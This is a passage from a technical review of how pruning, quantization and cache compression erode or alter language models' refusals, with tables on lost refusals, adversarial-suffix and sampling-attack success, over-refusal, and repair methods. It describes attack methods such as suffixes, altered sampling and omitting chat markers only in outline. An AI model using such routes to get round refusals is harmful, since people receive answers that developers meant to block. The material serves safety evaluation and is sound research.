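Hong and colleagues' 2024 audit found that moderate quantization was generally safer than pruning, but later comparisons only partly support this. The number of refusals a pruned model loses depends on the model, the sparsity and the importance score. A badly pruned model can also get a good safety score because it no longer writes coherent text.

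### Magnitude pruning at 10% and 20%

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, tested light pruning on six chat models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They set the smallest 10% or 20% of the weights in the linear layers to zero, ranking the weights across all those layers together, and sent each model the same 100 harmful prompts. They counted a reply as a refusal if its first 64 tokens contained a term such as "I cannot", "sorry" or "dangerous".

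The reported results include how many prompts changed between refusal and compliance after pruning, and how many of these changes were lost refusals. Subtracting the lost refusals from the total number of changes gives the number of prompts that only the pruned model refused.

| Model | Refusals lost at 10% | Gained at 10% | Lost at 20% | Gained at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
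| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

In tests by Li and colleagues, light pruning mostly changed which harmful prompts the models refused. The results are more mixed than their conclusion that compression systematically degrades guardrails. At 10% sparsity, no model refused fewer harmful prompts in total. At 20%, three models refused two to five fewer and three refused two or three more. With 100 prompts, net changes this small could be noise. Each lost refusal still matters, because a user can get an answer that the developer meant to block.

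Gemma-2-2B barely changed even at 20% sparsity, although it is the second smallest of the six models, while Mistral-7B lost seven refusals at only 10%. These results fit poorly with the paper's suggestion that larger models resist pruning better. The paper also suggests that refusals depend heavily on small weights. An engineer could test this by deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights and checking whether the model loses fewer refusals.

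Pruning also saves little memory at these levels. Li and colleagues rounded the weights of the same six models to 4 bits (NF4), which shrank the models much more than 20% pruning did. The models lost between 2 and 10 refusals, a similar range to 20% pruning.

Hasan and colleagues reported in 2024 that moderate pruning can make a model more resistant to jailbreaks. The net gains in the table are compatible with this, although they come from plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. But the keyword detector also counts a harmful answer that includes a warning as a refusal, and the experiment had no harmless prompts. The models that gained refusals may have started to refuse more of everything, as Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B seems to have done with requests written like jailbreaks. Showing convincingly that pruning improves safety would require measuring over-refusal and checking what the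 replies contain.

### Magnitude and Wanda at 50%

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to remove half the weights of two chat models, with two sets of calibration texts. The safety set contained harmful instructions from AdvBench and Llama-2's refusals, and the general set contained ordinary instructions and no safety-related ones. They then tested the models on 100 other AdvBench instructions.

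The table gives the percentage of replies without a refusal phrase. An adversarial suffix is text that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make the model comply. In the sampling attack, the attacker changes how the model picks its tokens and draws five replies. Chhabra and Khalili ran this attack with and without chat markers.

| Build | Plain request, no markers | Adversarial suffix | Sampling attack, no markers | Sampling attack, with markers |
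|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 16 | 9 | 27 | 0.6 |
| Wanda, safety texts | 17 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| Wanda, general texts | 17 | 24 | 32 | 2.2 |
| Magnitude | 60 | 35 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Wanda, safety texts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7.0 |
| Wanda, general texts | 4 | 13 | 12 | 11.2 |

When Llama-2 was given plain requests without chat markers, magnitude pruning raised the rate at which it failed to refuse from 16% to 60%, while Wanda raised it by one point with either set of texts. With the markers, the magnitude-pruned model failed to refuse only 1% of the time, even under the sampling attack. Chat programs add the markers automatically, so the 60% figure has little bearing on ordinary use through them. It matters more for someone who runs the model file directly and can leave the markers out.

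The choice of calibration texts had little effect on the success of plain requests but clearly affected attacks with a suffix. With general texts, pruning raised the success rate of these attacks from 9% to 24% on Llama-2 and from 1% to 13% on Llama-3. With safety texts, the rate rose only to 13% and 4%. The score, sparsity and models were the same, so the texts must account for the difference. However, the safety texts and the test requests both came from AdvBench, so the benefit may be smaller for other kinds of harmful request.

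There are no magnitude pruning results for Llama-3 because that model lost too much of its general ability. The exclusion was sensible, but it leaves only one model for comparing magnitude pruning with Wanda.

### Wanda and SparseGPT at 50%

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compares pruning, quantization and distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Its safety score averages a model's results on jailbreaks, harmful requests and over-refusal, each relative to the original model, so 100 means no overall change. The table shows this score and accuracy on GSM8K.

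| Build | Llama-3.1-8B, safety | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, safety | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 76.8% | 100 | 86.7% |
| Wanda, 50% | 100.7 | 19.5% | 76.7 | 75.8% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 100.9 | 36.9% | 78.3 | 74.9% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 95.7 | 4.4% | 89.3 | 39.4% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 99.1 | 9.3% | 92.3 | 41.9% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 98.0 | 73.3% | 93.1 | 86.6% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 84.4 | 71.6% | 86.8 | 86.6% |

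The safety score hardly differed between Wanda and SparseGPT but varied a great deal between models. On Qwen, quantization was safer than unrestricted pruning, as Hong and colleagues would have predicted. On Llama, however, the version quantized with GPTQ scored lower than every pruned version.

The safety scores of the 2:4 builds are suspect. On Qwen, the 2:4 builds were much worse at mathematics than the unrestricted ones, yet they scored higher on safety. Llama's 2:4 Wanda build answered 27.6% of MMLU's four-option questions correctly, little better than guessing, but kept 95.7% of its safety score. A model this damaged may give less harmful help simply because it can't give much help of any kind.

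Across 17 builds, including the distilled ones, the rank correlation between safety and general performance was −0.04. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that retained performance doesn't show that a model is still safe. Their conclusion is sensible, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it looks. If the safety scores count harmless nonsense from badly damaged builds as safe, the correlation could be close to zero even if milder damage reduces safety.

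### Nonsense can count as safe or unsafe

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and gives harmful answers to the other 10. After pruning, it refuses 45, gives harmful answers to 5 and writes nonsense for 50. A grader that looks for refusal phrases would count half as many refusals as before, and one that looks for harmful content would count half as many harmful answers. Both counts are correct, but they miss the main change, which is that the model now fails to respond coherently to half the requests.

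*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used a classifier to measure the toxicity of text from Llama-2-13B and pruned copies of it, using prompts meant to draw out hate speech. The original model's continuations were toxic 9.4% of the time. At 60% sparsity, the figure was 3.3% with magnitude pruning, 11.0% with SparseGPT and 11.2% with Wanda. Magnitude pruning, the crudest of these methods, therefore produced the safest model by this measure. Xu and colleagues explain that heavily pruned models write disfluent text, which classifiers often label harmless.

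Graders can also make mistakes on coherent but oddly formatted text. Von Rad and colleagues used a small classifier to label replies to jailbreaks, and it agreed with human labels in only 61.5% of the cases they checked. It labelled some refusals harmful when the model had replaced letters with digits, and some harmful answers safe when they had no punctuation. They argue that comparisons between builds are less affected because they used the same grader for every build. That argument holds only if the builds write in similar ways, and pruning can change how a model writes.

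An audit can avoid much of this confusion by sorting replies into refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and incoherent text. Reporting an ordinary capability score next to the safety results also helps readers see whether the model still works.

### Removing whole blocks

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed the blocks with the lowest Block Influence from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B lost 2 of 16 blocks, SmolLM2-1.7B lost 4 of 24, and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 7 of 28. The original models refused between 66% and 97% of 100 unsafe XSTest prompts, while the pruned models refused between 29% and 51%.

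General ability also collapsed. No pruned model kept more than 7% of its original score on mathematics or on function calling, which requires the model to name a software function and supply its arguments. The refusal detector, which searched the start of each reply for 27 phrases, agreed with human labels on 92% of a sample, so the fall in refusals is probably real. But the researchers did not check whether the replies that weren't refusals contained anything harmful, and many may have been useless.

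Training the pruned models on text written by the original ones, a step called healing, made refusals of unsafe and harmless prompts rise or fall together. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. When the training data included an equal share of safety examples, the healed model over-refused again, turning down 59% of harmless prompts. With no safety examples, it refused only 6% of harmless prompts, but also only 50% of unsafe ones. In SmolLM2, changing the training mixture lowered refusals of harmless prompts from 21% to 8% and of unsafe prompts from 75% to 43%.

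A combined score can hide this shift. The study's balanced score averages the share of unsafe prompts that a model refuses and the share of harmless prompts that it answers. The original Qwen model scores (97 + 49)/2 = 73. The model healed without safety examples scores (50 + 94)/2 = 72, although it refused only about half as many unsafe prompts. A model that never refuses anything scores 50, so a model can lose many of its refusals and still score fairly well. Before healing, the pruned Llama model kept 75% of its original balanced score, but only 39% of the original margin above 50.

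Longer training doesn't guarantee a full recovery of safety. Von Rad and colleagues tested a pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B from Nvidia. Nvidia had removed the later half of the blocks, then distilled the original model into the remaining ones on about 94 billion tokens. The pruned model recovered 99% of the original's MMLU score but only 86% of its safety score. A version with narrower layers instead of fewer blocks kept 84% of the safety score.

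### Bias and truthfulness

Nonsense output is less likely to distort tests that make a model choose between fixed answers, because the evaluator compares the probabilities of the answers instead of judging text the model writes. On two such tests of stereotyping, Xu and colleagues found that bias in Llama-2-13B stayed about the same or increased as they pruned more weights, except with magnitude pruning. Bias changed erratically with that method, which they attribute to its sharp loss of performance.

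Measured bias changed more for some groups than the averages showed. With SparseGPT, raising sparsity by 10 percentage points could noticeably change the bias against one group while barely changing the overall score, and there was no clear pattern in whether bias rose or fell. An engineer who knows who will use a model therefore has reason to check the results for those groups separately.

Pruning also barely changed the relative gap in perplexity between two English dialects. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 27.4 on tweets in African American English and 19.0 on tweets in White-aligned English. After Wanda removed half the weights, the perplexities were 32.8 and 23.1, so the ratio stayed at about 1.4.

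In the *UNICOMP* study, neither activation-aware method was consistently better at preserving fairness. At 50% sparsity, Wanda kept 85% of Llama's fairness score and SparseGPT kept 71%, but on Qwen Wanda kept 58% and SparseGPT 67%. SparseGPT did better on truthfulness, keeping 92% of Llama's score and 97% of Qwen's, compared with 89% and 94% for Wanda. It also did better on both models under the 2:4 pattern.

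Training after pruning can restore a model's conversation skills without restoring its truthfulness. Xu and colleagues removed half the weights of Llama-2-7B and compared fine-tuning it for chat before pruning with fine-tuning it afterwards. When they pruned with SparseGPT, fine-tuning afterwards gave a higher score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10 (5.18 against 4.12), but a smaller share of answers that were both truthful and informative (36.5% against 57.5%). With Wanda, that share was also smaller (35.9% against 41.9%).

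### Does a shifted refusal direction explain the losses?

Chhabra and Khalili argue that pruned models lose safety because pruning changes their refusal direction. Refusal still depended on a single direction in every pruned model they tested. Removing that direction made the models comply more often, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. But this direction differed from the one in the original model.

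| Build at 50% sparsity | Cosine with original direction | Success of suffix attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Wanda, safety texts | 0.351 | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B, Wanda, general texts | 0.539 | 24% |
| Llama-2-7B, magnitude | 0.337 | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, Wanda, safety texts | 0.732 | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B, Wanda, general texts | 0.902 | 13% |

A larger shift in direction did not always come with a larger loss of safety. In both models, Wanda with general texts kept the direction closer to the original than Wanda with safety texts did, but it was less safe. In Llama-2, the magnitude build and the Wanda build with safety texts had almost the same cosine, but suffix attacks succeeded nearly three times as often against the magnitude build.

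The low cosines may also partly reflect how the researchers chose the directions. They computed a candidate at every layer and at several token positions, and kept the one that controlled refusal best. In Llama-2, the chosen token position changed after pruning, and in two of the three builds the layer changed too. Directions from different layers or positions can differ even within one unpruned model. The build with the highest cosine, Llama-3 with general texts, was the only one whose layer and token position both stayed the same. Comparing directions at the same layer and position would show how much pruning itself moves them.

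Chhabra and Khalili also tried to repair the pruned models. In the layer where the original direction $r$ had been found, they changed the matrices that write to the skip connection to

$$W + \alpha\, r r^\top W,$$

which strengthens the part of the layer's output that lies along $r$. They set $\alpha$ to 0.01 or 0.02. For the magnitude-pruned Llama-2, the failure rate on plain requests fell by a fifth, from 60% to about 48%, still three times the original model's 16%. For Wanda with general texts, the success of suffix attacks fell from 24% to about 14%. General accuracy hardly changed.

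The repair confirms that the direction affects refusals in a pruned model. It doesn't show that a shift in the direction caused the losses, because strengthening the direction might also make an unpruned model refuse more. The same paper attributes the greater safety of quantized models to their almost unchanged directions. Some of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds are counterexamples, because they lost many refusals although their directions had hardly changed too.

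### Comparing the scores at equal perplexity

At equal sparsity, Wanda preserved Llama-2's refusals much better than magnitude pruning did. It also scored higher on five ordinary question sets, averaging about 61% when calibrated on general texts, compared with about 54% for magnitude pruning. Wanda may therefore protect refusals only because it does less damage overall. Testing this would require comparing pruned models with the same perplexity.

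None of these studies does this for refusals, but Xu and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison for truthfulness. They pruned Tülu-2-13B, a chat model based on Llama-2, in several ways, including a 4:8 pattern that removes four of every eight consecutive weights.

| Build of Tülu-2-13B | WikiText-2 perplexity | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, 50% | 7.58 | 52.8% |
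| Wanda, 4:8 | 7.56 | 34.0% |
| SparseGPT, 4:8 | 7.37 | 33.0% |
| Magnitude, 2:4 | 9.34 | 35.1% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 9.39 | 26.4% |
| Wanda, 60% | 9.26 | 29.1% |

Magnitude pruning did better at both levels of perplexity, by 19 points at the lower one. This advantage may not be real, because a trained classifier graded the answers and seems to have given higher scores for some kinds of damage. At 60% sparsity, magnitude pruning raised perplexity to 13.47, yet 66.7% of the answers counted as truthful and informative, more than for any of the lightly pruned models. In the 7B model, magnitude pruning did worst at equal sparsity. With half its weights removed after fine-tuning, the model gave good answers 30.5% of the time with magnitude pruning, 41.9% with Wanda and 57.5% with SparseGPT.

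There is therefore no good evidence that activation-aware scores protect safety behaviour better than magnitude once perplexity is equal. An engineer could test this with little effort by sending the same harmful and harmless requests to two builds with equal perplexity and having people sort the replies. Wanda at 50% sparsity gives Tülu-2-13B a perplexity of 6.60, and magnitude pruning should reach the same figure at about 43%. If the sparsity is fixed in advance, Wanda is still the safer choice of the two on the present evidence, although the supporting refusal results come from a single model.

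## Adding safety data to the importance score

Llama models pruned with Wanda resisted jailbreaks better when the calibration texts contained refusals. Changing those texts is the easiest way to add safety data to a score, but Wanda still uses them only to measure the size of each input. Researchers have also built scores that count lost refusals, scores that use gradients on harmful requests, and compression methods that adjust a model to make it refuse again.

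### Counting the refusals that a layer loses

An engineer can lower the precision of one layer at a time, as in a perplexity scan, but count lost refusals instead of measuring perplexity. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) did this for the attention cache in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, leaving the weights at 16 bits. The cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model needn't recompute them, and it can take up most of the memory in long conversations.

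Their measure, which they call ConditionalFlip, is

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{prompts the original refuses and the compressed copy answers}}{\text{prompts the original refuses}}.$$

If the original refuses 90 prompts and the copy answers 9 of them, the flip rate is 10%. Prompts that only the copy refuses don't affect the rate.

Xu and colleagues rounded the cache of each layer to 3 bits and sent the model at least 50 prompts. The worst layer was in a different place in each of these four models (layer numbers start at 0):

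| Model | Worst layer | Flip rate for that layer | Layers with a flip rate above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 68.8% | 8 of 28 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 5.4% | 0 of 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 34.2% | 12 of 32 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 31 | 23.5% | 33 of 48 |

With the whole cache at 4 bits, Qwen lost 90.3% of its refusals on AdvBench. Keeping layers 0 and 1 at 16 bits reduced the loss to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. Keeping two layers chosen by an attention-based score at 16 bits instead left the loss at 88.9%.

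That comparison did not test choosing layers by perplexity, which might have worked well for Qwen. Qwen's perplexity was already 1,803 times the original with a 6-bit cache, so a perplexity scan would probably have revealed the problem. Mistral is a better argument for counting refusals, because with a 4-bit cache its perplexity rose by only 3% but it lost 15.2% of its refusals.

Protecting whole layers helped Mistral much less. With its three worst layers at 16 bits, it still lost 13.7% of its refusals. Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale reduced the loss to 7.3%. In Gemma, a 2-bit cache lost 92.0% of refusals, and the same grouping reduced this to 2.7%. Xu and colleagues explain that a few channels with very large values can make rounding coarser for the channels that refusals depend on. Separate scales fix this, unless refusals depend on the channels with large values themselves.

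An engineer could run the same scan on weights, although the worst layers might be different. The scan also needs enough prompts. If the original model refuses 50 prompts, one changed answer moves the flip rate by 2 percentage points, so small differences between layers mean little.

### The four-layer example with refusals

In the earlier example, an engineer could keep two of four layers at 4 bits and chose A and B because lowering them to 3 bits raised the loss most. A scan could also measure how many refusals the model loses when each layer is lowered to 3 bits.

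| Layer | Rise in loss at 3 bits, in nats | Flip rate at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 1% |
| B | 0.05 | 2% |
| C | 0.02 | 14% |
| D | 0.01 | 3% |

Ranking the layers by flip rate protects C and D instead. A compromise can use a weighted score,

$$S_l = \beta\,\frac{\text{flip}_l}{\sum_k \text{flip}_k} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{\Delta_l}{\sum_k \Delta_k},$$

where $\Delta_l$ is the rise in loss. Dividing by the totals puts percentages and nats on a common scale. With $\beta = 0.5$, the scores are 0.29 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.41 for C and 0.10 for D, so the engineer protects A and C. Any $\beta$ between about 0.23 and 0.82 gives the same choice.

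| Layers kept at 4 bits | Predicted flip rate | Predicted perplexity (originally 8) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 17% | 8.24 |
| A and C | 5% | 8.49 |
| B and C | 4% | 8.84 |
| C and D | 3% | 9.20 |

Setting a limit on the flip rate may be easier than choosing $\beta$. A and C give the lowest perplexity with a limit of 5%, and B and C do with a limit of 4%.

As with perplexity, the layers' separate effects may not sum to their combined effect, so the engineer also has to measure the chosen combination. If compressing either of two layers removes the same refusals, the sum counts them twice. In Mistral's cache, compressing layer 3 alone removed 34.2% of refusals, and compressing the first four layers together removed 81.6%. In Qwen's cache, keeping the first four layers exact worked less well than keeping only the first two exact.

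### Squared gradients on harmful requests

Counting flips for every weight would take far too long. Al Hakim and colleagues use gradients in a method they call Critical Weight Protection. It scores each weight as

$$S(w) = I_{\text{safe}}(w) - \beta\, I_{\text{gen}}(w),$$

where $I$ is the weight's average squared gradient, as in the Fisher score. They compute $I_{\text{safe}}$ on AdvBench and $I_{\text{gen}}$ on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, with 128 examples from each. They add a similar score for fairness, based on how differently the model rates stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The highest-scoring weights stay at 16 bits, and AWQ rounds the others to 4.

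In their method section, Al Hakim and colleagues define the safety loss as cross-entropy on AdvBench but don't specify which replies the model has to predict. AdvBench pairs each harmful instruction with the opening of a compliant reply, such as "Sure, here is". If they used these openings, they measured sensitivity on compliant replies rather than refusals.

Squaring the gradients makes this less of a problem than it seems. Suppose a model chooses between refusing, with probability $p$, and complying, and let $z$ be the log-odds of refusing. The squared gradients are

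$$(1-p)^2\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}\right)^2 \text{ for a refusal} \quad\text{and}\quad p^2\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}\right)^2 \text{ for compliance.}$$

Scoring on refusals and scoring on compliance rank the weights identically for a single prompt, but over many prompts they differ in which prompts count most. If the model refuses a prompt with probability 0.99, that prompt's scores are multiplied by 0.0001 when scoring on refusals and by 0.98 when scoring on compliance. At a refusal probability of 0.60, the factors are 0.16 and 0.36. Scoring on refusals therefore emphasizes prompts where the model is close to complying, which are probably the ones most at risk from compression.

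The subtraction is harder to justify. With $\beta = 1$, a weight with a safety sensitivity of 5 and a general sensitivity of 6 scores −1, while a weight with sensitivities of 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.1. The method therefore gives the second weight priority for protection, even though the other is 25 times as sensitive on the safety data. The score favours weights that matter more for safety than for general performance, but refusals also depend on weights that matter for both.

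Al Hakim and colleagues kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits and repeated their test in three languages. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

| Model and language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, English | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 57.1 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
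| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 87.1 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

The gains over AWQ are large, but those for Llama are suspicious. Keeping original weights should bring a model's behaviour back towards the original, but the protected Llama gave safe replies to over four times as many Korean prompts as the original. Rounding the other 40% of the weights may have made the model refuse more prompts of all kinds, as 4-bit rounding seems to have done in Kaya's Llama model. The paper has no over-refusal test to check this. The protected Llama did well on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary English instructions, so it hadn't stopped answering in general.

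### The cost in bits per weight

Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 gives an average of

$$0.6 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 4 = 11.2$$

bits per weight, before counting scales. The file must also record which weights are exact, which can take up to one more bit per weight. At 11.2 bits, 7 billion weights take 9.8 GB, compared with 3.5 GB at 4 bits. AWQ without protection is therefore not a fair baseline.

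Al Hakim and colleagues also protected smaller shares of Llama-3.1-8B's weights and compared their score with SNIP. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two sets of harmful prompts. The averages are calculated from the shares and again exclude overhead.

| Share at 16 bits | Bits per weight | HEx-PHI, Critical Weight Protection | HEx-PHI, SNIP | Do-Not-Answer, Critical Weight Protection | Do-Not-Answer, SNIP |
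|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11.2 | 7.3 | 8.3 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 40% | 8.8 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 3.4 |

For comparison, the attacks succeeded 9.0% and 6.0% of the time against plain AWQ, and 9.7% and 6.1% against the original model. At every share of protected weights, Critical Weight Protection did better than SNIP on HEx-PHI but worse on Do-Not-Answer, so the paper's conclusion that it outperforms SNIP is too strong. HEx-PHI results also improved slightly as the method protected fewer weights, though they should have got worse if protection caused the extra safety.

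An 8-bit copy is a fairer baseline for the 40% version. In the same study, attacks on Llama in LLM.int8() succeeded 8.7% of the time on HEx-PHI and 5.6% on Do-Not-Answer, compared with 7.0% and 5.1% for the 40% version, which uses 8.8 bits with protected weights. The gap on HEx-PHI is five prompts out of 300. The 20% version is more encouraging because it uses less memory than the 8-bit copy and did better on both sets, though only by a few points.

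Al Hakim and colleagues tested whether the ranking matters for fairness by inverting the fairness score and protecting the same share of weights. Fairness was then worse than with plain AWQ. They report no such test for safety. Comparing their method with protecting a random 60% of the weights, or the 60% most sensitive on ordinary text, would show how much the safety data adds.

*MixQuant* (2026) compares several importance scores with every model at 3.0 GB. With AWQ as the quantizer, KL scores gave a perplexity of 9.31 and an average accuracy of 58.2%, while scores based on quantization error gave 9.36 and 58.9%. Adding a flip-rate score and a refusal test to such a comparison would show whether safety data improves the choice of layers.

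### Repairing a quantized model

*Q-resafe* describes a repair method that trains the model after quantization. It sends each prompt to the original and the quantized model, and treats the original's reply $y_w$ as better than the quantized model's reply $y_l$. It then minimises a standard preference-training loss,

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_Q(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_Q(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

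where $\pi_{Q_0}$ is the quantized model before repair, $\pi_Q$ is the model during repair, and $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the original's reply becomes more likely and the quantized model's reply less likely. SNIP scores determine which weights the training may change, and the method recomputes them every 1,000 steps.

The researchers repaired a 4-bit Llama-2-7B chat model using harmless conversations, and varied the share of weights that the training could change.

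| Share of weights updated | Successful attacks | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 0% | 42.2% | – |

Q-resafe presents the rise to 42.2% as proof that identifying the critical weights matters. But with 0% of the weights updated, there is no repair, and updating every weight worked best. The results show that the training restores refusals and that the score saves time. Ordinary preference training without the score also reduced successful attacks on another 4-bit build to 2.4%, the same as Q-resafe, but took 3.8 GPU hours instead of 1.2. An experiment that updated randomly chosen weights would show whether SNIP picks useful ones.

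A version without training keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounds the others. At a sampling temperature of 0.95, attacks succeeded 29.8% of the time against the original Llama, 37.1% against AWQ and 30.6% against this version. The paper labels it 4-bit, but if it keeps the default 60% of weights at 16 bits, it would also average 11.2 bits per weight.

### Changing what quantization tries to preserve

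Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, use no safety data. They rely instead on the difference between a chat model and the pretrained model it came from. Before rounding, their method applies rescalings and rotations that cancel out in the full-precision model but change its rounding errors. It chooses them to minimise

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{chat}}\,\Vert\,q) - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{base}}\,\Vert\,q),$$

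where $q$ comes from the compressed copy and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The first term pulls the copy towards the chat model, and the second pushes it away from the pretrained one. The first covers the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely, and the second covers the 500 whose probabilities differ most between the two models.

Suppose a reply to a harmful request can begin with "I", as in "I can't", or with "Sure". The chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.80, and the pretrained model gives it 0.10.

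| Copy's probability for "I" | Divergence from chat model | Divergence from pretrained model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.026 | 0.794 | −0.57 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1.146 | −0.86 |
| 0.88 | 0.026 | 1.596 | −1.17 |

Ordinary KL divergence is the same for the first and last copies. The new loss is much lower for the one that refuses more, but it is also lower for that copy than for an exact match, so it could encourage over-refusal. The rescalings and rotations limit how much over-refusal can result, since they can only change rounding errors.

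Wee and colleagues compared their method with OSTQuant, which it extends. Both methods stored weights and activations in 4 bits and used 128 Wikipedia samples for calibration.

| Model | OSTQuant, perplexity | New method, perplexity | OSTQuant, SafetyBench | New method, SafetyBench | Original, SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.29 | 8.41 | 57.5% | 60.1% | 62.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.28 | 7.56 | 48.9% | 49.7% | 50.0% |
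| Qwen2-7B | 8.18 | 8.23 | 66.5% | 66.8% | 69.4% |

This comparison is much fairer than those with 16-bit weights. The new method scored higher on safety in all three models despite slightly worse perplexity, but only the gain on Llama-3.1-8B is sizeable. SafetyBench is also a weak test of refusals, since an abliterated Llama scored as well on it as the original.

In Wee and colleagues' results, lower perplexity always came with a higher SafetyBench score among the four older methods that kept Llama-3.1-8B usable. This is evidence against their conclusion that perplexity and safety are decoupled. Perplexity stopped being a good guide to safety when a method optimised for something other than perplexity.

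In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use harmful prompts to repair a different kind of damage, the loss of refusals when someone fine-tunes a chat model. They first train a linear classifier at each layer of the original model to separate activations for harmful and harmless prompts. When they quantize the fine-tuned model to 8 bits, they keep its outputs for harmless prompts close to their previous values and push activations for harmful prompts further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary.

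After fine-tuning on data that was 20% harmful, Llama-2-7B had a harmful score of 51.0 on part of AdvBench. Q-realign reduced it to 11.0, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 47.9% to 47.3%. The comparison left the other models unquantized, so it doesn't show what ordinary 8-bit rounding would have done. The result also concerns fine-tuning damage at 8 bits, not damage from 4-bit rounding.

### Safety scores for pruning

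*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that chooses which channels to skip while the model is running. It stores activation statistics for harmful and harmless prompts in advance. When a new batch of prompts arrives, a small trial run shows which set its activations resemble more. If they are closer to the harmful set, the method reserves places for the channels that were most active on harmful prompts and fills the rest using an ordinary score similar to Wanda's.

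With the safety step, Llama-2-7B pruned at a ratio of 0.3 had an accuracy of 0.741 in deciding which prompts to refuse, measured against the unpruned model's decisions. Without it, accuracy was 0.575 according to the paper's text and 0.624 according to its table. The gain on Qwen2.5-14B was smaller, from 0.820 to 0.858. The versions with and without the safety step use the same amount of computation. The method doesn't shrink the stored model, because a later prompt may need the skipped channels. The reference statistics and test prompts both came from the WildJailbreak dataset, so prompts with unfamiliar wording may not trigger the protection.

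Li, Wang and Duan (2026), in *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*, studied models that take both images and text. They run each calibration example with and without an instruction to be safe, and score weights as

$$|W_{ij}|\sqrt{\max\big(\lVert A_j^{\text{safe}}\rVert_2^2 - \lVert A_j^{\text{plain}}\rVert_2^2,\ 0\big)},$$

where $A_j$ contains the activations of input $j$. This is Wanda's score with the size of the input replaced by how much the safety instruction increases it.

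They compared the scores at equal sparsity, with the safety instruction in the prompt. At 50% sparsity, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B gave safe replies to an average of 83.5% of harmful queries with their score, 70.4% with Wanda and 71.1% with SparseGPT, compared with 78.0% before pruning. However, all three benchmarks contain only harmful queries, so damage from pruning can by itself raise the rate of safe replies. Plain SparseGPT, which uses no information about safety, raised InstructBLIP's rate from 86.6% to 95.5%.

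### Over-refusal

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) measure both sides of the trade-off. They remove weights linked to harmful replies instead of protecting weights behind refusals. They collect safe and unsafe replies from the model, compute a Wanda score on each set using only the reply tokens, and divide the unsafe score by the safe one. The weight's size appears in both scores and nearly cancels, so the ratio mostly shows which inputs are larger during unsafe replies. The method prunes 10% of one matrix at a time and stops once it has removed about 3% of the weights.

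| Model | Unsafe replies, before and after | Over-refusal, before and after | Usefulness out of 10, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
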